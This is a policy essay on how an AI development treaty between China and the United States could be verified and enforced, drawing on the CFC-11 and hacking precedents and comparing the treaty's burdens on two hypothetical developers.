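The CFC-11 case was about whether Beijing could control small private factories, while the hacking dispute was mostly about whether it would give up something useful its own agencies were doing. The fall in intrusions suggests Beijing could restrain those agencies, or at least make them more careful, when the consequences of continuing became more serious, but the later charges suggest the restraint did not last.

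### Six ways of checking

In both cases, outsiders collected their evidence without entering China. Inspectors checking an AI treaty would probably need to get much closer. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), they must confirm that a developer's chips did the work it declared, that this work was permitted, that nobody ran anything else on those chips, and that no large clusters are hidden elsewhere. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these the inspectors check least well.

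Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of checking, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | How it would work | Needs the host's cooperation? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they have done | Yes | Skilled attackers have often defeated such features |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips | Yes | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
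| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' activity with the declared work | Yes | Imprecise, with technical problems still unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Yes, to work well | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Yes | Staff may lie successfully |
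| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | No | Nobody outside can easily judge how well it works |

The first three layers still need a government's cooperation, but they try to remove the need to trust it. For example, the government has to let inspectors install a power meter, but if the meter is secure, the inspectors don't have to believe what the government says about how it uses its chips. None of these layers is ready, and Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around them until engineers have made substantial progress.

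Chip security would be especially difficult between China and the United States, because each would have to trust hardware that the other might have designed or altered. Companies usually can't repair a flaw in a chip after making it. Replacing four million H100 chips, about as many data-centre processors as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost an estimated $120 billion.

The sensors would work more like an audit. A developer would declare its training code, data and results. Inspectors would rerun random pieces of the work on computers they trusted and check whether the results nearly matched. They would then compare the total declared work with the chips' electricity use to see whether the chips had also run some other job. Small discrepancies would be hard to interpret, so this method suits a limit on very large runs better than a strict ban on small ones.

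Researchers are still working on how to verify compliance when the parties do not trust each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later asked about a period, the developer would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The method does not address computers the developer never declared.

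Methods that rely on people are simpler and available now. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, so many people would know about a forbidden project of that kind and could reveal it. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will need to know. These methods would also be weaker in China, where the state controls researchers' travel and can silence those who talk. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff as a protection, but Beijing would have to agree to them.

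If China refused all cooperation, outsiders could detect violations only by gathering intelligence. That intelligence could be badly wrong, as American claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003, and a government often cannot publish its evidence without exposing its sources. Beijing could dismiss an accusation of cheating, as it dismissed accusations of hacking.

### Finding a data centre nobody has declared

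Satellite monitoring also requires no permission from the country being observed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that states could start using it within a year, but that the images probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from others.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be for satellites to miss it. A data centre drawing 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and an entire 100-chip installation fits in a shipping container. In the one test the paper relies on, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of the four below that size.

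These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. A state might build underground, inside a factory or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied how easily others could detect an underwater site.

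A hidden cluster of that size, ten thousand H100s, would reach the 2025 draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. It would need about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in China's proposed export rules. Satellites might therefore be enough to verify a treaty that restricted only the very largest runs, but verifying the draft's limits would also require close control of the chips.

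New chips are easier to control than old ones. A few companies make nearly all the essential parts, so inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the data centre. But by mid-2026 the world already had about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, counted in H100 equivalents. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would trace much of the remainder but still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, far more than a secret project would need.

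### How far the two cases apply to AI

The scientists in South Korea and Japan had a great advantage because making or using CFC-11 releases some of it, and the wind carries it to instruments that the offending country does not control. Larger breaches release more. The measurements were public, and two networks agreed on the global trend, so Chinese officials could question the size of the emissions but could hardly claim they were invented.

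AI training produces heat and uses electricity, but so do hospitals and aluminium plants. A developer can store a finished model on a few discs and never release it. Victims of hacking could examine their own computers, but a secret training run leaves no trace on anyone else's. The closest substitute for the drifting gas is the supply of chips, but tracking it works only if China lets inspectors into its own chip factories as well as its data centres.

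AI should be easier to police than foam making in one respect. Frontier training involves a handful of well-known companies that need scarce chips and a great deal of power, whereas foam was made by many small businesses across many provinces, some little more than workshops. Beijing has more control over each AI company than it had over a foam factory, so a large forbidden training run by a major developer would be hard to explain as a failure of local enforcement.

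The leadership's willingness is much more doubtful. China lost little by giving up CFC-11, but it could lose economic and military power by giving up more capable AI. Chinese officials share many American worries about AI, though a government can worry about unreliable AI and still want its own models to be the best. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The hacking promise is a better guide than these shared worries, and it suggests that compliance would depend on whether Beijing kept expecting serious consequences for a breach.

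If inspectors found a forbidden run, they would have to decide whether the government was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations by their companies, since a government should normally learn of them before foreign inspectors do. Failure to report would count as a sign of complicity. In the CFC-11 case, however, Beijing reported no production for years because it had not found most of it, and the proposed rule would have treated that ignorance as a sign of complicity. Inferring complicity would be fairer for a run using tens of thousands of chips, which officials could hardly overlook.

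Outsiders may also discover a breach too late to reverse its effects. The rise in CFC-11 emissions took five years to become public, and emissions took about another year to return to normal. In 2019, foam and other products in eastern China still held roughly 75,000 extra tonnes of the gas, which will leak out for years. Similarly, a developer could train a forbidden model in a few months, copy it, and still have it after truthfully reporting that the run had stopped.

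## The same treaty duties applied to a Chinese and an American developer

This section compares two hypothetical AI developers, one in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco. Each has a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and a few smaller clusters elsewhere, and their models are equally good. Private shareholders control both companies. The Hangzhou company has state funds among its smaller investors, its senior researchers need permission to travel abroad, and it publishes the weights of most of its models. The San Francisco company keeps its weights secret and sells access over the internet, and the Pentagon is one of its customers. Since neither company is ahead, any difference in how much a treaty burdens them should come mainly from their countries' domestic structures.

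Suppose both countries accept five duties adapted from the 2025 draft agreement. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, either company would pass the draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours, which leaves no time to compare how the two governments would respond. This example therefore raises the ceiling to 10²⁶ FLOP, which either company would reach in about twelve days. No country has carried out duties like these under an AI treaty, so most of what follows is inference from existing law and earlier agreements.

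### Registering computing clusters

Under the draft, each government must list the location, type and number of the chips in every large cluster, with serial numbers where available. The US government has some experience of collecting such information. Its reporting rules, which Trump revoked in 2025, covered large data centres as well as training runs (Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). A president could try to revive them. Sharing the list with China would be harder, because a federal criminal statute forbids officials from disclosing companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and Congress would probably have to provide that authority.

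In China, the State Council could issue a regulation requiring registration. Delay would most likely come from a military or security agency that did not want foreigners to know where its chips were, including any it rented from the Hangzhou company.

The serial numbers would probably expose the Hangzhou company more than its rival. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia may be able to match a serial number to a chip's first buyer. A complete register could therefore help Washington work out which chips had been smuggled to Hangzhou and who had sold them. If the company feared for its suppliers, it might omit those chips, which would make China's first register false. An amnesty for chips already in the country would remove most of that motive, though American prosecutors would dislike it.

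If either company left out its main data centre, the other government would soon notice, because satellites can spot a site that large. Smaller clusters are easier to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. For an omitted cluster in the United States, there would also tend to be building permits, company filings and former employees willing to talk.

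### Reporting serious incidents

Both countries already have some rules for reporting incidents. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours. A California law passed the same year gives large AI developers fifteen days to report critical safety incidents to a state office. To meet a treaty's reporting duty, the United States would need a federal rule, probably based on a statute, and China would need to extend its rules to incidents that happen inside a company, such as a model that escapes its test environment without harming anyone.

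The delays would arise in different places. The San Francisco company's lawyers might hold back a report because someone could use it in a lawsuit. The Hangzhou company would have less reason to defy its regulator, but officials might hesitate to tell Washington about an embarrassing failure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the American proposal was for an alert between governments. Officials on both sides would therefore decide what to pass on.

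An alert could reveal what a model can do and which weakness it exploited, perhaps before anyone had fixed the weakness. That risk is similar for both countries. A cover-up would be easiest to discover if the incident had victims abroad. Otherwise, an American employee would be more likely than a Chinese one to tell a journalist.

If the treaty covered only incidents a government knew about, either government could comply by asking its companies few questions. If it also covered incidents a government should have known about, a tribunal might expect more of the Chinese government, because it has stronger powers to demand reports.

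### Testing models before release

The legal change would be smaller in China than in the United States, which would have to turn a voluntary programme into a legal requirement. China already reviews AI services, and MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that this review is "easily adaptable" to safety. Adapting it would probably be harder than that suggests, because the review mostly concerns political content and China has no clear authority to judge dangerous abilities.

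MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, wants a neutral standards body to write common tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would apply them to every model, including Chinese ones with published weights. The United States could require cloud companies and sites such as GitHub to check that a foreign model had passed before hosting it. This would let the United States enforce part of the rule against the Hangzhou company without relying on the Chinese government, but only in the American market.

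Under the 2025 draft, international staff would run the tests. The other government might receive a summary, but it would not gain access to the model unless the owner agreed. Both countries would have trouble hiding an untested release, since it would be public, but it would be much easier to submit one model for testing and release another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests running the tests in a secure part of the chip that can confirm the model's identity without revealing its weights. They warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

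How each company releases its models also matters. If testers missed a danger, the San Francisco company could withdraw its model the same day, but the Hangzhou company could not withdraw weights that thousands of people had downloaded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of model weights, notes that Chinese service rules give officials no power to recall copies held abroad. The same testing duty would therefore protect the United States from a mistake in Hangzhou less well than it would protect China from one in San Francisco.

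### Admitting inspectors

The American government would need a statute like the one for chemical inspections, and the San Francisco company could refuse consent and make officials seek a warrant. The Chinese government would need to issue a regulation and decide to admit the inspectors to the country. The Hangzhou company would have little say, but a security ministry that used the same data centre could object and might outrank the agency in charge of the treaty.

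Both governments could use the draft's provision for lighter inspection at sensitive sites. Beijing might cite official work in the building, and Washington might cite the Pentagon's contract. If both succeeded, foreign inspectors would have the least physical access to two of the world's most important data centres.

How much inspectors learn would depend on how they check. Scher and Thiergart consider cameras much less invasive than rerunning samples of a company's work, which may require access to its code and data. The draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they saw. Because the two companies are equally skilled, their methods would be worth about the same to a rival. China would probably lose more secrets about government activity, as the Soviet Union might have in the 1980s.

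Inspectors would know at once if they were refused entry, but they would find it harder to detect work that a company had moved to an undeclared building before they arrived.

### Stopping a training run

Suppose that each company starts a run that will pass 10²⁶ FLOP on the twelfth day, and that inspectors warn of this on the third. Beijing could order the Hangzhou company to stop that afternoon. An American agency could do the same if Congress had given it the power, but the San Francisco company could ask a court to suspend the order. A temporary restraining order can last fourteen days, so a judge who granted one to allow time to read the arguments could unintentionally let the run pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

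The remedy is to require permission before the run begins. A company that sued over a refusal would then have to persuade a judge to order the government to approve the run, which is much harder than winning a short delay. Both countries would need this rule if the ceiling were as low as the draft's, because officials could not do much in three hours.

The risk in Hangzhou is that senior officials would secretly tell the company to continue. This would be hard to hide at a declared data centre, where monitoring equipment would show inspectors that the chips were still in use. An American breach would leave a court record. In both countries, outsiders would have to rely on intelligence or whistleblowers to detect breaches away from declared sites, and Chinese whistleblowers would take the greater risk.

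### Which country bears more

All the entries below are inferences. Those on legal change are the best supported because they rest on existing law and on the American experience with chemical inspections.

| Duty | More legal change | More exposure | More likely to comply alone | More economic loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register clusters | United States | China | United States | Small for both |
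| Report incidents | United States | About equal | United States | Small for both |
| Test before release | United States | About equal | About equal | United States, slightly |
| Admit inspectors | United States | China, slightly | About equal | About equal |
| Stop a run above the limit | United States | About equal | China at first, then the United States at hidden sites | About equal |

The United States would have to change its laws more than China under every duty. It is also more likely to be the only one complying over the life of the treaty, because a small hidden computing cluster would be less likely to be discovered in China. But China could be the one complying alone at first if the limits took effect before Congress acted.

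The Chinese developer is more exposed in this example, even though American companies worry a lot about theft. They worry largely because they are ahead. When the two companies have equally good methods, the remaining difference in exposure comes mostly from what their governments have kept hidden.

The two companies have nearly equal economic losses because they are the same size. A testing delay might cost the San Francisco company more, since it earns money from each release while its rival gives many models away. Beijing might also find it easier to support a struggling developer with loans or contracts. Both effects are too small to support strong conclusions about real companies.

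### When one side has most of the chips

If the San Francisco company instead had 800,000 chips and the Hangzhou company still had 100,000, a hundred-day run could use nearly seventy times the permitted computation in San Francisco and roughly nine times in Hangzhou. Because the ceiling would hold both companies to the same amount, the American developer would now give up far more, even with no change in American law.

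In one of Scher and Thiergart's short stories about how an agreement might come about, an American company, working with the government, develops a system that can do almost all the work people now do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build something much more capable, and threatens war if they continue. To avoid war, the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly. Because China has much less computing power, the monitoring falls mostly on the United States.

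China's domestic structure hardly matters in this scenario. Few inspectors would visit Hangzhou, so Beijing would have few secrets to protect and little to enforce. Washington would have to change its law, expose its most valuable technology and give up the gains from faster development. The usual fear of cheating would also be reversed, with Beijing worrying about a secret American project. American courts and newspapers would give Beijing some reassurance, though less if the project had moved into a classified facility.

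In the story, China might also be compensated with access to older American models or a share of the economic growth, even though the United States would bear most of the monitoring. In return, the United States would avoid a possibly nuclear war. American senators might still see the terms as surrender to a threat.

Scher and Thiergart offer the story as plausible, not as their main forecast. Its date for the breakthrough, early 2026, has passed without such an agreement. But the gap in chips is real. Epoch attributed less than 6% of the world's frontier total to China, though some chips with unknown owners may also be there.

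Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for accepting such an unequal loss. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles limited both superpowers to zero. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because the Soviet Union had more. The Soviet Union accepted this partly because it wanted American missiles out of Europe. This suggests that a leading country will sometimes give up more if it values what the other side gives up. In Scher and Thiergart's story, however, China would have less to offer.

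A country with a large lead would also lose more by leaving. The 2025 draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. In this example, the United States would have eight times as many chips to lose. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are hard to enforce, and a government determined to leave might keep its chips.

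The gap partly reflects American policy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption against selling H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review, but Stanciuc reports that Washington kept chip controls out of the September talks on incident alerts. Selling China more chips would even out the monitoring by helping China catch up, which few American negotiators would consider a good trade by itself.

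In another of the stories, both governments merge their AI companies into national projects before they negotiate. That would largely remove the difference between state-linked and private developers, but a lead in chips would remain. Treaty drafting can do more about the difference between developers than about a lead in chips.

### Rules based on computing power and results

A treaty can avoid arguments about which companies belong to the state by applying its duties above a certain amount of computation. Both companies in the example would then face the duties, whoever owned their shares. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, favours this approach partly because it affects few companies. In 2024, he expected only a handful to train models near the frontier, each once or twice a year.

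This reduces the inequality in coverage, but the United States would still need a statute. It also puts more of the burden on the country with more chips. A fixed threshold would also gradually favour the company with better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a training run just below the threshold could match one about eighty times larger today. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but that would require monitoring smaller clusters.

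A duty to ensure compliance can let each government choose its domestic methods. Washington might attach conditions to a training licence, while Beijing might issue an administrative order. This reduces the legal change required, because China would not need an independent regulator and the United States would not need direct control of its companies.

Letting each government choose how to enforce the treaty makes compliance harder to judge if one of them relies on unpublished instructions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a domestic regulator has legal authority over the companies in its country, whereas foreign inspectors need evidence that doesn't depend on that authority. Negotiators should therefore leave enforcement to each government but require both to produce the same evidence. They should also require each government to achieve a result. If the treaty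 required only diligent use of domestic powers, Washington might comply by trying in good faith to enforce the rules, even if it lost in court.

### Limits on inspection

Managed access mainly reduces how much a developer reveals to inspectors. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests the chip is busy with undeclared work, but the auditor learns nothing about the work itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that a company can still run a finished text model but cannot efficiently join the groups for a large training run. Inspectors could check the equipment without reading any code.

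These methods would help both companies, and the San Francisco company most if it was ahead. They would do little to detect banned research that needs few chips. Slower connections would also restrict some legitimate work. The bigger danger is that governments would label too many data centres as sensitive. Beijing might find this easier because it has more influence over what happens inside them, though the Pentagon could spread its work across several American sites. A cap on sensitive sites in each country would help, as long as inspectors could still verify the chips there.

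Matched quotas address the worry that one country will use inspections to harass the other. The 2025 draft allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year in each country. The 1987 missile treaty also gave both sides the same number of short-notice inspections, starting at twenty a year and falling to fifteen and then ten.

Equal numbers of inspections do not give equal assurance when one country has more to inspect. If the United States had 400 large clusters and China had 50, twenty inspections at different sites in each country could cover 5% of the American clusters and 40% of the Chinese ones. An equal quota would reduce American exposure to inspection but leave China less certain that the United States was complying. Quotas proportional to the number of clusters would correct this, but would require eight inspections in the United States for every one in China. Continuous monitoring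 of declared sites would make the choice of quota less important, and challenge inspections could then concentrate on suspected hidden sites.

### Staged and different duties

Introducing the agreement in stages gives each government time to do what it finds difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with joint declarations, followed by better communication, annual confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems, and advance notice of major training runs. The two countries would test their inspection methods before the full agreement took effect. This schedule would give Congress time to legislate and reduce the risk that only Chinese developers faced the limits at first.

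That risk would disappear if the limits took effect only once both countries' laws were in place. But either government could then delay the treaty by doing nothing, and the delay would help the country with more chips.

Registering data centres in stages creates a similar problem with hidden chips. Scher and colleagues consider registering sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This would match the work to the number of available inspectors, but they acknowledge that it would give governments more opportunity to move chips into secret data centres.

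A treaty can address the gap in capability more directly by giving the two countries different duties. China might accept monitoring of how its companies use imported chips, and the United States might sell it more of them. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how chips are used could replace some country-wide export bans and raise American companies' revenue. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on an approved system of regulation, which would give Beijing a continuing reason to comply.

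Among American companies, Nvidia would gain by selling more chips, while the San Francisco developer would lose by facing a stronger competitor. China would get better hardware but depend more on a supplier that could cut it off. The bargain would narrow the gap in computing power, but the United States would still need legislation, and a later Chinese withdrawal would be more dangerous.

### Pledges signed by companies

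The two companies could also sign the same promises themselves. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in both countries. It says the leading Chinese developers have all signed a voluntary safety pledge and the three main American ones publish some of their evaluations. The essay goes too far in describing all these organisations as closely tied to the state, but company pledges are practical with so few participants. They could build on the safety commitments that Z.ai, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

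Company pledges almost eliminate the difference in how much the law must change in each country, because they require no Senate vote and no inspection warrants. They also expose few secrets if each company decides what to publish. For the same reasons, they offer little protection against a company that breaks its pledge, and a chief executive can drop a burdensome pledge much faster than a government can leave a treaty.

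Even voluntary promises can bind the two companies differently. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, and American shareholders may sue if the promise misled them. The Hangzhou company would have more to fear from its government than from its customers or investors. Beijing could make it keep the promise, or tell it to secretly ignore the promise.

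Beijing may not regard an American company's promise as independent of Washington. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, cites research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The Chinese researchers treated the company's ability as part of American state power. Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, have probably strengthened that impression. A Chinese official who thinks this way would want to know whether Washington would let an American company keep its promise in a crisis.

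Common testing methods and incident reports are the most promising subjects for company pledges, because a company can adopt them without giving up its next model. A pledge to stop large training runs would be much weaker, because the companies that signed would lose ground to any that refused, and American competitors that agreed to limit development might face an antitrust case. They would probably ask Congress for protection before they stopped, so the pledge would still need the legislation it was supposed to avoid.
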